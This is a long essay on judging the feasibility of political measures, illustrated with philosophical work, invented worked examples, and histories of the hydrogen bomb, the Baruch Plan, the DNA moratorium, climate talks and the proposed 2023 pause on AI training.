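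The answer also depends on who is asking. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, argues that we use feasibility claims to settle which actions belong among a decision-maker's options. So it seems the governor can't use his reluctance to rule out signing, since he has to decide whether to give in to it. But a campaigner choosing whether to spend a year on the bill has to treat the same reluctance as a fact about the world. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* criticizes Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, and also Wiens, for judging feasibility from the outside when its purpose is to guide the person acting. A historian always judges from the outside, so she has to say whose position she is reconstructing.

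#### A company with competitors

Suppose the head of a laboratory says, "We couldn't pause, because our rivals would have overtaken us." He may mean that the company could not stop its own training, which is false because it could have switched off the machines, or that it could not stop and also keep its lead, which could well be true. Hamlin points out that two actions may each be feasible even if nobody can do both, and calls this a question of "co-feasibility". On the second reading, the company could have paused but chose to protect its lead.

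A company's defenders can reply that a pause would have cost it too much. Some philosophers hold that an outcome is infeasible if reaching it would require too great a sacrifice. Southwood objects that sacrifice and feasibility seem to be different questions, and that every alternative may require an even greater sacrifice. If a pause would have cost the company a third of its value, that may be an excellent reason for not pausing, but we can weigh that reason only if we first admit that the company had a choice.

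A better defence is that competition would have forced out anyone who paused. Perhaps the board would have dismissed the chief executive within a month and appointed somebody who restarted the training, so he could have begun a pause but not sustained it. But the board could have kept him, so we then have to ask whether the board could have sustained the pause, and perhaps whether the investors could have. Each of them may have been unwilling to do so, but so far we have not found anyone who was unable to.

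The head of the laboratory may also have meant that he could not make the whole industry pause. In that case, his rivals' unwillingness is a real soft constraint on him. If there are five laboratories, each head can truthfully say that he could not have made the other four pause, but this doesn't show that any of them was unable to pause his own.

An agreement might still have been hard to reach. Suppose each of the five companies had an 80% chance of joining, independently of the others. The chance that all five would have joined is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice, each company's decision would have depended on what the others did, so the true figure could have been much higher or lower. Southwood notes that even if every member of a group can do her part, we still have to ask whether they can work together. An industry has no head who can decide for it. Anyone who claims that "the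 industry" could have paused should therefore say who would have brought the companies together, and how likely that person was to succeed.

#### A legislature

The conditional test can give a useless answer if we treat a whole legislature as one agent. The test then asks how likely the legislature would have been to pass a bill if it had tried, and the answer is close to 100%, because a majority that tries to pass a bill has the votes to do it. By that standard, parliament could have passed nearly every bill it ever rejected.

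For the bill's sponsor, the figure is much lower. If she had introduced the bill and worked hard for it, she might have had a 15% chance of passing it, given the other members' interests. This figure is usually more informative because it measures what the law's supporters could have achieved.

Silva writes that an American senator who wants to make a healthcare bill more likely to pass need only vote for it. She may lose her seat because of that vote, but in Silva's view this risk has no bearing on whether the vote is feasible. I think he is right about her vote, but that doesn't show that passing the bill was feasible. If the bill was twenty votes short, she could not have passed it by voting differently.

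Voting for the bill was feasible for every senator, so those who voted against it are answerable for doing so and cannot excuse themselves by blaming the others. The sponsor's 15% describes the difficulty she faced and does not excuse the people who created it.

The sensible rule is therefore Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's, under which an agent's own unwillingness doesn't make a measure infeasible for that agent, but other people's unwillingness makes it less feasible. This is another reason for every claim to say who could have acted.

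### Successes that were flukes

Southwood and Wiens argue in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”* (2016) that something can happen without having been feasible beforehand. People often defend an ambitious proposal by saying that the abolition of slavery once looked hopeless too, but this argument assumes that whatever happened must have been feasible.

Southwood and Wiens would say that an outcome can happen without having been feasible. One example is the survival of Nicholas Alkemade, a British air gunner who jumped without a parachute from a burning bomber at about 18,000 feet in March 1944. The fire had ruined his parachute, but pine trees and snow broke his fall, and he got away with a sprained leg. Another example is a Californian couple's winning two separate lotteries on the same day in 2002, at odds of 1 in 24 trillion.

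They call an outcome fluky if it would happen in only a small enough share of the possible worlds that match the actual circumstances. One objection is that if we described the circumstances in enough detail, down to the position of every branch, Alkemade's survival might have been certain. They answer that such a description would hide how easily the fall could have killed him. They would use the level of detail in the account of the circumstances that historians settle on.

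For a vote in parliament, that account would normally include the parties' seats, the interests at stake and the calendar, but not the fog that kept three opponents at an airport that morning. If a law passed by two votes because of the fog, its passage is poor evidence that a similar law could have passed a year earlier. Southwood and Wiens don't say how rare an outcome has to be to count as a fluke. A bill that passes with a 30% chance has had some luck, but far less than someone who survives an 18,000-foot fall.

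Their argument also applies to failures. If a measure could have succeeded only by a fluke, nobody missed a real chance, though trying may still have been right. Southwood and Wiens say that Alkemade had no duty to survive but arguably had a duty to try, because he had much to gain and little to lose by jumping. Similarly, a historian who concludes that a campaign for a pause never had a serious chance hasn't shown that running it was wrong.

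### Working through a case

Here is the procedure applied to the village siren, with invented facts and figures. The agents are the two councillors who wanted the siren in 1975 and needed one more vote.

**An assessment of feasibility should list everyone who could block the measure and what each stood to lose.** The political scientist George Tsebelis calls such people or bodies "veto players". The list should include those who act after the decision, such as courts and suppliers.

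| Who could block the siren | What they stood to lose | What might have moved them | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three hotel owners on the council, if all voted no | Guests who learn that the street floods | A siren out of sight of the hotels | 30% that at least one gives way |
| The county, which owns the bridge where the gauge must go | Blame if the gauge fails | A letter in which the village accepts responsibility | 80% |
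| The telephone company, which owns the line | Almost nothing | The rent | 95% |

If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the councillors' chance of getting the siren is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 23%. The hotel owners are the main obstacle, so the historian should spend most of her time on them. She should look for signs that one of them wavered and use his account books, if they survive, to check what he stood to lose. People who fear a measure vote according to that fear, even though they often overestimate the damage.

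**One test of feasibility is whether a policy window was open.** The political scientist John Kingdon developed this idea in a 1984 book, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three mostly independent streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political events such as elections and changes in public mood. A window opens when the three meet, which can happen on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, or after a disaster. People who start drafting a proposal only once the window has opened are often too late.

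In the village, the river might have reached the hotel steps in January 1975, when the siren's maker already had a model on sale and a council election was due in March. That would have been an opportunity to get a siren approved. By June, the hotels would have been full and nobody would have wanted to talk about floods.

It is circular to say that a policy window was open because one law passed and closed because another failed. The historian should establish when the window opened and closed from evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as newspaper coverage, the council's agenda and the date of the first workable draft. An open window also helps rival proposals, so after the high water in January the council might have spent the money on sandbags instead.

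**A feasibility estimate should include the chance that the measure would have been kept after it was adopted.** The siren had to be working on the night of the flood in 1980. If there was a 10% chance each year that the council would remove it or let it break, its chance of lasting five years was 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Multiplying this by the chance of installing it gives a chance of roughly 13% that it would have been installed and still working in 1980.

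Some philosophers call an outcome feasible only if it would be stable. It is more useful to estimate a measure's chance of being adopted separately from its chance of lasting, because measures need to last for different lengths of time. A six-month pause only has to last six months, while a licensing system that collapses after six months has probably achieved nothing. The risk of collapse can also change over time. An agency that has staff and a budget, and whose rules companies have adapted to, is usually harder to abolish in its fifth year than in its first.

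**Feasibility can depend on what else the same people were trying to do.** Wiens gives the example of a shopper with $100 who can buy twenty items at $5 or ten at $10, but not both. Politicians also have limited time and a limited number of favours to call in. A critic may be right that a legislature could have passed any one of six AI laws in a given year, but wrong that it could have passed all six. Silva thinks Wiens takes this too far, because by Wiens's reasoning nobody could call baking a chocolate cake feasible without first checking whether she could also cook all her other favourite dishes. Silva would assess each measure by itself first and only then ask which ones fit together, which is also the easier order for a historian.

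### Which evidence to trust

Most of the figures above would be guesses in a real case, and some kinds of evidence allow much better guesses than others. The best evidence comes from people close to the decision, at a time when misleading others would have cost them something. For questions of feasibility, I would rank the usual sources in this order:

1. **Votes and other formal decisions.** They have consequences, and the people who make them had the power to decide. The final margin can mislead, though, because waverers often join the winning side once the result is clear. A bill that lost by thirty votes may have been two votes short the evening before. Members also vote for bills that they expect somebody else to stop.
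2. **Drafts and amendments.** If a clause disappears between March and May, somebody probably objected to it. Successive drafts show what the supporters gave up and whether it won them any votes. The first draft may be a poor guide to what they wanted, since people often ask for more than they expect to get.
3. **Private records from the time.** Letters, diaries and emails can show a motive that nobody would admit in public. A party manager's private count of promised votes can be better than the official result, especially if the leaders cancelled the vote because the count looked bad. But people bargain and boast in private too, and the records that survive are seldom a fair sample.
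4. **Lobbying.** Money spent and letters sent show who expected to lose and how much they cared. The predictions of ruin in those letters deserve little trust. Silence is hard to interpret, because an industry may spend nothing on a bill either because it can live with it or because it is sure that the bill will fail.
5. **Polls of the time.** They have the same weakness as PauseAI's polls, and the answers can also change with the wording.
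6. **Later recollection.** The person may have been in the room, but her memory is open to hindsight bias.

The order would be different for other questions. For example, a diary usually shows what somebody believed better than a vote does. A lower-ranked source can also outweigh a higher-ranked one. If a retired senator remembers promising the sponsor her vote, and her former assistant independently says the same, their accounts may be better evidence than a lopsided final result.

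### Two common errors

The fact that a measure wasn't adopted doesn't show that it was infeasible. In the case of the minister's licensing law, suppose an analyst thinks the law was equally likely to be promising, with a 60% chance of passing if the minister proposed it, or unpromising, with a 5% chance. Either way, there was a 10% chance that the minister would propose it. The probability that no law would pass was then 94% if the law was promising and 99.5% if it was unpromising. Learning that no law passed therefore lowers the probability that it was promising only from 50% to about 49%.

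If the analyst instead learns that the minister proposed the law and lost, the probability falls to about 30%. A failed attempt is much stronger evidence about feasibility than the absence of an attempt.

Because ministers avoid hopeless proposals, the fact that nobody proposed a measure is evidence that it couldn't have passed, but often weak evidence. If a minister would have proposed a promising law 10% of the time and a hopeless one 1% of the time, her not proposing it lowers the probability that it was promising only from 50% to about 48%. The evidence would be stronger if she usually proposed laws that she thought could pass and was good at judging which ones could.

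The other error is to conclude that a measure was feasible because it was popular. Suppose the village has 400 voters, and 280 of them (70%) want the siren. Each hotel owner won his seat by 50 votes. If a hotel owner opposes the siren to protect his bookings, and only 15 of his voters care enough to switch to his opponent, his majority falls by 30 and he still wins by 20.

Popular support matters more when people will change their votes over the issue, when an election is near, or when they can decide it in a referendum. Anyone who cites a poll on pausing AI as evidence that a pause was feasible should therefore explain how the people who answered it could have pressured those who had to agree.

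## Comparing with earlier attempts to restrain a technology

The probabilities in a feasibility estimate need evidence, and a single case provides little. Suppose governments once tried to halt a dangerous technology and failed. An optimist who thinks such attempts succeed half the time would have given that failure a 50% chance, while a pessimist who thinks they succeed one time in ten would have given it 90%. The failure supports the pessimist's view only slightly. Ten failures in ten independent attempts would support it strongly, because the chance of that run is about 0.1% on the optimist's view and 35% on the pessimist's.

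In their research on forecasting, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished the inside view from the outside view. People taking the inside view study the obstacles in one case, while those taking the outside view ignore most of the details and look at how similar cases ended. Kahneman and Lovallo thought the outside view was much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people applied both with equal skill. Adding detail to the inside view may even do harm, because a fuller account of the barriers to a plan can make people more confident in the story they are telling about it, as Jewell and Cherp (2023) warn in *The feasibility of climate action*.

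### Feasibility spaces

Jewell and Cherp study whether countries can cut emissions as fast as climate plans require. In an earlier paper, *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), they proposed weighing the costs of a measure against the capacity of the people who would have to bear them. Their later article turns this into a method for combining the inside and outside views. A "feasibility space" is a chart that places past cases by their outcomes and by the conditions in which they occurred. The researcher builds it in five steps:

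1. Define the target case, which is the measure in question, with its scale, place and date.
2. Find reference cases, meaning past cases that resemble it in the ways that matter.
3. Measure their outcomes on a common scale. A cut of 50 power stations means one thing in Belgium and another in China, so the researcher might use the share of national electricity instead.
4. Plot the reference cases by outcome and by the conditions that probably affected it.
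5. Add the target case, see how far it lies from the others, and go back to the inside view to explain any gap.

One of their examples is a chart of national promises to stop burning coal for electricity. It places countries by how much they depend on coal and how well their governments function, and a line marks where the estimated chance of a promise reaches 50%. In another example, Vinichenko and colleagues charted how quickly countries had reduced their use of fossil fuels. They marked zones with many, few and no precedents, and a separate zone for declines driven by a crisis.

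A measure that falls in an empty part of the chart may still be possible. Jewell and Cherp allow for unprecedented attempts, but anyone who claims that such a measure would have worked has to explain what made this case different.

### Choosing the cases

A researcher should write down the rule for including a case before looking up any results. Otherwise, a campaigner for a pause will think of the ozone treaty of 1987, an opponent will think of the nuclear arms race, and both will be choosing cases by how they ended. For AI, the rule might cover every proposal since 1940 to halt or limit a technology before its wide use, provided that a government or a recognised body of experts formally considered it. Proposals that never got past a committee would then count as much as those that became treaties.

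If the rule for choosing cases requires close resemblance to AI, the researcher may have three cases left. If it is looser, critics will say that washing machines have nothing to do with AI. Vinichenko and colleagues found hundreds of declines in fossil fuel use, mostly in small countries. They kept only large electricity systems and dropped declines that came from war or economic collapse, since no climate plan proposes either. These exclusions are reasonable because they concern the conditions in which a decline happened. But a test of AI measures also needs to include failed attempts. The chart leaves out countries where fossil fuel use did not fall, so it can show how fast a decline has been but not how often an attempt at one succeeds.

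Even an honest search for past cases can mislead if some outcomes are better recorded than others. Suppose half of all attempts at restraint succeed, but historians have recorded 90% of the failures and only 30% of the successes, because a weapon that exists is easier to notice than one that nobody built. Of every hundred attempts, the researcher will find 45 failures and 15 successes, and conclude that restraint works a quarter of the time.

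Cases can also influence one another. The two best-known attempts to restrain nuclear weapons, in 1946 and 1949, involved many of the same people, and the failure of the first affected how they approached the second attempt. Counting them as two independent failures would overstate the evidence.

### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, and its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like by adding fuel. In the 1940s, American physicists expected it to be about a thousand times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

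On 23 September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear weapons programme, and one of its members, Lewis Strauss, soon urged the others to respond with an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission's General Advisory Committee considered his proposal at the end of October. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

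All eight members present hoped the world could avoid the weapon but disagreed about how. Six, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally not to develop it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi instead proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

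The five commissioners then split three to two against the bomb. Truman asked for advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes, they recommended going ahead. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded, he said the United States had no choice.

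Nobody at that point knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. According to *In Any Light* (1989), by the historians Peter Galison and Barton Bernstein, physicists at Los Alamos already feared by February 1944 that the fuel would lose heat too quickly to ignite. The apparent remedy was to add tritium, a form of hydrogen that was very hard to produce. Calculations in 1950 made the design look even worse. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not find an approach that worked until early 1951, and the United States tested a device based on it on 1 November 1952.

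Earlier that year Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, had tried to have the test postponed. He believed it would end the last chance of an agreement to prevent such weapons. He took his case to Acheson but never reached Truman.

In 1982 McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books that the United States and the Soviet Union may have missed a great opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. He had a personal connection to the subject, having worked with Oppenheimer on nuclear advice in the early 1950s (Los Angeles Times, 1988). But he thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, racing ahead or renouncing the bomb alone, and that the real failure was that nobody showed him a third option.

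#### What was materially possible

The third option was a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. It would have covered two countries, each with a leader who could order his scientists to comply. It would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because the Americans had detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949 by collecting radioactive debris abroad and could have looked for debris from a larger explosion the same way. Both sides could have continued theoretical work. Bundy stressed that nobody could be sure of having a hydrogen bomb without testing it, so a ban on tests would have come close to a ban on the bomb.

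A hydrogen bomb would have been hard to define in a treaty. Physicists were already considering atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel added to strengthen the blast, so a treaty would have had to say how much fusion was too much. Writers still disagree about whether the first Soviet hydrogen bomb was tested in August 1953 or November 1955, because the 1953 device got most of its energy from fission and the Soviet Union didn't test a design like the American one until 1955.

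To prevent hydrogen bombs, the ban also had to come before the first successful test, so the opportunity, if there was one, lasted from the autumn of 1949 to November 1952.

Strauss believed that waiting would have left the United States at Moscow's mercy. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of an American weapons laboratory, compared the actual tests and concluded that the Americans would have had time to catch up even if they had done nothing until the first Soviet test, in August 1953. A rough calculation supports him. The American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. Had it started in August 1953, it would have produced a test in May 1956, six months after the Soviet test of November 1955. In the meantime, the United States would still have had far more atomic bombs. The calculation assumes that the Americans would have found the right design as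 quickly as they actually did, which took some luck.

#### What people believed and considered

Bundy admitted that some details of his test ban came from hindsight, since his readers had lived with the atmospheric test ban of 1963 for almost twenty years. But the central idea was in writing by 30 October 1949, and Conant had suggested something similar even earlier. Galison and Bernstein quote a letter of May 1945 in which he recommended giving equal priority to all-out research on the new weapon and a push for an international arms commission.

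They also correct the usual picture of two fixed camps. Oppenheimer and Fermi both supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and opposed it again in October 1949. Of the main participants, only Teller was consistent. The counterfactual in which Oppenheimer supports Fermi and Rabi requires a smaller change if his position was still changing. On 21 October he wrote that exploring the weapon was unavoidable, and less than ten days later he opposed any development.

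The proposal then received almost no attention. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it, or that Acheson ever studied it. Some of the neglect looks accidental, so by Levy's test it would take only a small rewrite of history to imagine officials taking up the idea. The committee obeyed an order to keep its advice secret, while supporters of the bomb lobbied the Pentagon and Congress. A naval aide suggested that Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant should help Truman's three advisers, but the advisers got less eminent staff, who kept to their own departments' views.

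Oppenheimer, Acheson and Lilienthal also had reasons not to champion the Fermi–Rabi idea. Oppenheimer warned George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, that any arms control plan looser than the existing American one would cause too much argument to be approved in time. All three had worked on that plan in 1946 and seen the Soviet Union reject it. To imagine them championing the Fermi–Rabi idea, a historian has to remove some of that experience as well as the secrecy.

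#### Whether it was politically feasible

The chances of an American offer and of Soviet acceptance need separate estimates. Truman could have defended an offer more easily than outright renunciation, because it would have let research continue, which was part of what Strauss and his allies wanted. But the Communists had just won in China, and Senator Brien McMahon was hinting at trouble in Congress if Truman refused a crash programme. By 19 January Truman had already decided that the military chiefs' case for the bomb made good sense. An offer was possible but unlikely, and Oppenheimer or Acheson would probably have had to fight for it.

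By 1952 the odds were worse. The scientists had a working design, the military had a date for the test, and Acheson would not try to stop a programme with so much momentum. Bundy thought Acheson was almost certainly right that it was unstoppable. Someone separately suggested delaying the test until after the presidential election, which was three days after the test date, but Truman objected that this would let politics interfere with national security.

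The Soviet evidence is discouraging. In 1982, Bundy found no sign that Stalin had hesitated. Historians later learned that a group under the physicist Igor Tamm had begun work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, well before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, a member of that group, wrote in his 1990 memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project. He thought they would have taken any American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

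Sakharov was in his twenties when he joined the project and did not take part in Stalin's decisions, so this is an informed judgement, not a report of what Stalin said. He was also writing about the United States giving up or suspending its own work, not about a mutual ban that each side could check from outside. But leaders who suspected a trick in a unilateral halt would probably have suspected one in a mutual ban. They also had an obvious reason to refuse a ban on anything stronger than atomic bombs, because it would have preserved the American lead. In 1949 the United States had more than a hundred atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had only just tested its first.

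Stalin's death on 5 March 1953 makes 1952 harder to judge. If Bush had won a delay of only four months, the decision would have passed to President Eisenhower and to Stalin's successors. Nobody in 1952 could have planned on that, so an agreement reached this way would have depended a good deal on luck.

The phrase "missed opportunity" therefore covers several measures with different findings:

- Unilateral renunciation in 1949 was considered and rejected.
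- An offer of a test ban in 1949 was possible, but the people with the power to make it hardly thought about it.
- Acheson considered a postponement in 1952 and declined to pursue it.
- An actual agreement with Stalin was probably out of reach, though nobody tested this by asking him.

Bundy would accept most of this. He wrote that the most important question was why nobody even tried to get the ban, and that he was not claiming a better inquiry would have produced it or that Stalin would have agreed to it.

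### The Baruch Plan

The plan that left Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer wary was much more ambitious than a test ban. In March 1946, their report proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity, and that the United States hand over its bombs in stages. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. He added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this last requirement would have given the United States a hidden veto, because it could have obtained the survey and then withdrawn after giving up very little.

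Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made the opposite proposal. Countries would first destroy their atomic bombs, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would then punish its own violators. Only the United States had any bombs. At the end of the year the Soviet Union and Poland abstained from the vote on Baruch's plan, which was widely understood as a rejection.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, so removing one would not have changed the result. A gentler American negotiator would still have faced mutual distrust and conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

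This finding covers only one plan. A later article in The New York Review of Books observed that nobody seriously considered a modest deal under which the Soviet Union could build some bombs and both sides would accept limits on their number and use. People now cite the episode in arguments about AI. One blog post, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted measures. That may be true, but the failure in 1946 is weak evidence for it, because the partial deal was never offered and might also have failed.

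### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some of them worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments until they understood the risks better. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, attached safety conditions to its grants in 1976.

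As far as anyone knows, laboratories observed the moratorium, although it had no legal force. Several conditions helped. It covered a few specified kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. Leaders of the field had asked for it, and Berg had already put off an experiment of his own. There was little money to lose, since Genentech, the first major company to exploit the technique, was not founded until 1976. A biologist who ignored the request would also have struggled to publish the results or get another grant.

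But "everywhere" was an exaggeration. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that used modern biology to develop weapons, and American grant conditions had no influence there. The case shows that researchers can stop briefly without a law or a disaster to prompt them, but it is poor evidence about how rival states behave.

### The dispute over "Losing Earth"

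In *Losing Earth*, a 2018 New York Times Magazine article, the journalist Nathaniel Rich argued that the world almost solved climate change between 1979 and 1989, and that nothing stood in our way except ourselves. His story ends in November 1989 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where ministers from more than sixty countries discussed freezing carbon dioxide emissions. The American delegation, with help from Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, kept a binding target out of the final statement.

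His critics accepted most of his account of events but rejected his explanation. Robinson Meyer, in The Atlantic, objected that the article put too little blame on the Republican Party and the fossil fuel industry. Naomi Klein, in The Intercept, argued that the late 1980s were a terrible time for such an agreement, because faith in free markets and hostility to regulation were at their height. If she is right, the political conditions for an agreement were missing even though the scientific facts were known and the public was paying attention.

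The claim also conflates adoption, survival and benefit. A target at Noordwijk would have been a statement by ministers. Making it binding on the United States would have required a treaty and the votes of 67 senators, and meeting it would have required a decade of changes to power stations, cars and factories. The Senate did approve a climate treaty in 1992, but it only set industrialised countries the aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and American emissions in 2000 were well above that level. So even if ministers came close to agreeing on stronger wording in 1989, that doesn't mean the world came close to stopping climate change.

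### A collection of technologies not pursued

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has looked for the cases that people forget. He has gathered about 160 candidates in which someone delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology, and he describes a sample of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The reasons vary a great deal:

- Inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
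- Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme.
- A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network.
- Treaties ended the military weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era.
- Of roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, they gave up most.

An obvious objection is that many of these technologies didn't work or weren't worth the money. The United States stopped work on nuclear-powered aircraft after spending money on them for years, when missiles could do the job better. Maas also lists Project West Ford, a plan to bounce military radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. The needles went up in 1963 and worked, but communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. We can't learn much from either case about whether a government would give up something it badly wanted.

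Maas concedes that cost or apparent failure explains some of his cases, but he says people tend to apply this explanation to all of them. They assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. He thinks that risks, treaty commitments or public pressure were decisive in a few cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher can check what officials wrote about the technology's prospects before they cancelled it, and whether another country later made it work. The many nuclear weapons programmes that states abandoned are the strongest group by the second test, because atomic bombs work. But some of those states had an ally's bombs to protect them.

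Even if every case were sorted correctly, the collection would not give a success rate, because it has no matching list of failed attempts at restraint. If 40 of the 160 cases turned out to be deliberate restraint for safety reasons, the success rate would be 40% if 60 other attempts had failed, but about 1% if 4,000 had. The collection does disprove the claim that nobody ever gives up a technology that looks useful.

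### What carries over to AI

The table compares the four cases with a hypothetical limit on the largest AI training runs in March 2023. It is a very rough feasibility space. The entries are judgements, and the cases are included because they are famous, not because a fair rule selected them.

| Measure | Who had to comply | Commercial value at the time | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Recognised disaster | Result |
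|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Two great powers, later all states | Uncertain | Only with inspectors inside the country | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Rejected |
| Test ban on hydrogen bombs, 1949–52 | Two governments | None | Probably, from debris | None from this weapon | Never offered |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Some hundreds of laboratories | Small | Mainly through publications | None | Adopted for about seven months |
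| Binding emissions target, 1989 | Dozens of governments and their energy industries | Enormous | Largely, from fuel statistics | Drought and heat in 1988, of disputed cause | Removed from the text |
| Limit on large training runs, March 2023 | Perhaps ten companies | Large and growing | Partly, from chips and electricity use | None | Not adopted |

The number of actors in AI in 2023 looks fairly favourable to restraint, since far fewer organisations had to comply than in the biologists' 1974 moratorium. But the biologists shared a profession and a main source of funding, while the AI companies were competitors, and the test ban collapsed even though it involved few actors. The longer an AI measure must last, the more developers it has to cover, because cheaper training brings in more of them every year.

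**Commercial value.** The only measure in the table that anyone adopted came before the technology had much commercial value. Zaidi and Dafoe list private development among the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology, which governments funded and controlled. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a project's completion was distant and uncertain and there was nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. AI companies sell each model while they build the next. The climate case, which is not encouraging, is closer to AI in this respect.

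Other countries can detect a hydrogen bomb test because its debris drifts across borders, but a training run leaves no such trace. The lesson from Fermi and Rabi that still applies is to find and limit the step that a developer can neither skip nor hide. For AI, the best candidate is assembling very large numbers of chips. It is a weaker candidate than a test explosion because the same chips can also run existing models, and an inspector outside the building can't easily tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one.

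Military value may matter as much as any factor in the table. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The test ban would have been one if it had happened. The lack of examples makes a treaty between the United States and China seem less feasible, more so than a pause by a few companies. How much it matters depends on how far governments saw AI as a weapon in the year in question.

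**A recognised disaster.** Zaidi and Dafoe think that the destruction of two cities at the end of a terrible war helped make radical proposals respectable in 1946. AI had produced nothing comparable by 2023. They warn that future technologies may not cause visible harm before people try to govern them. But the plan that followed Hiroshima failed, and the biologists stopped before anyone had fallen ill. A disaster can put a measure on the agenda, but in 1946 the bombings had also shown both governments how valuable the weapon was.

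## Could the laboratories have paused in 2023?

The open letter of March 2023 is easier to test than most proposals because its organisers specified an action, a threshold and a duration, and some of the people they addressed answered within weeks. They dated it 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March as the day Bengio, the AI researcher who founded Mila, co-signed it. Most newspapers reported the letter at about that time, so 29 March is the better starting point for measuring how fast the laboratories reacted.

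### What the organisers asked for

The Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the companies did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them.

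The pause would not have required anyone to withdraw a product or stop research on smaller models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), dated 31 March, explained that it applied to models larger than GPT-4, which it called a "very small pool". But "larger" and "more powerful" are different thresholds, because a developer chooses a model's size in advance and finds out how capable it is only by training it. Under a size limit, OpenAI could have gone on improving GPT-4 all summer, though some of those improvements would have broken a limit on capability. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so Google could not have known whether its own next model was over the limit unless OpenAI published one of those figures.

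The letter had 31,810 signatures by August 2026. The Decoder named several early signatories, including Musk, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and three DeepMind researchers. None of them ran a laboratory close to training a successor to GPT-4. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter, which gave his critics a reason to doubt his motives but has no bearing on whether a pause was possible.

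The claim that "the laboratories could have paused" covers at least three measures, each of which would have run from about April to October 2023:

- OpenAI alone promises to train nothing larger than GPT-4.
- The leading American and British laboratories make that promise together and let outsiders check it.
- Every laboratory in the world that could train such a model does the same.

The organisers asked for a worldwide pause. People who say a pause was easy are often thinking of OpenAI, while those who call it hopeless usually have China in mind.

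### What Altman and his rivals answered

Altman replied on 13 April, speaking by video to an audience at MIT. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". An earlier draft of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman said the company was not doing so and would not "for some time". Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter. He also pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release.

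Altman had a reason to play down his plans, and The Decoder (2023) noted that his statement conflicted with a February analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley. But later events support his statement. In June he repeated that OpenAI had not started on GPT-5, and in May 2024 the company announced that it had only recently begun training its next frontier model.

If Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI could have accepted the demand and given up almost nothing, since the organisers were asking it to refrain from something it did not plan to do. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reports that, at the same MIT event, he said the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. If OpenAI believed this, it would have given up even less by promising not to build a bigger model for six months.

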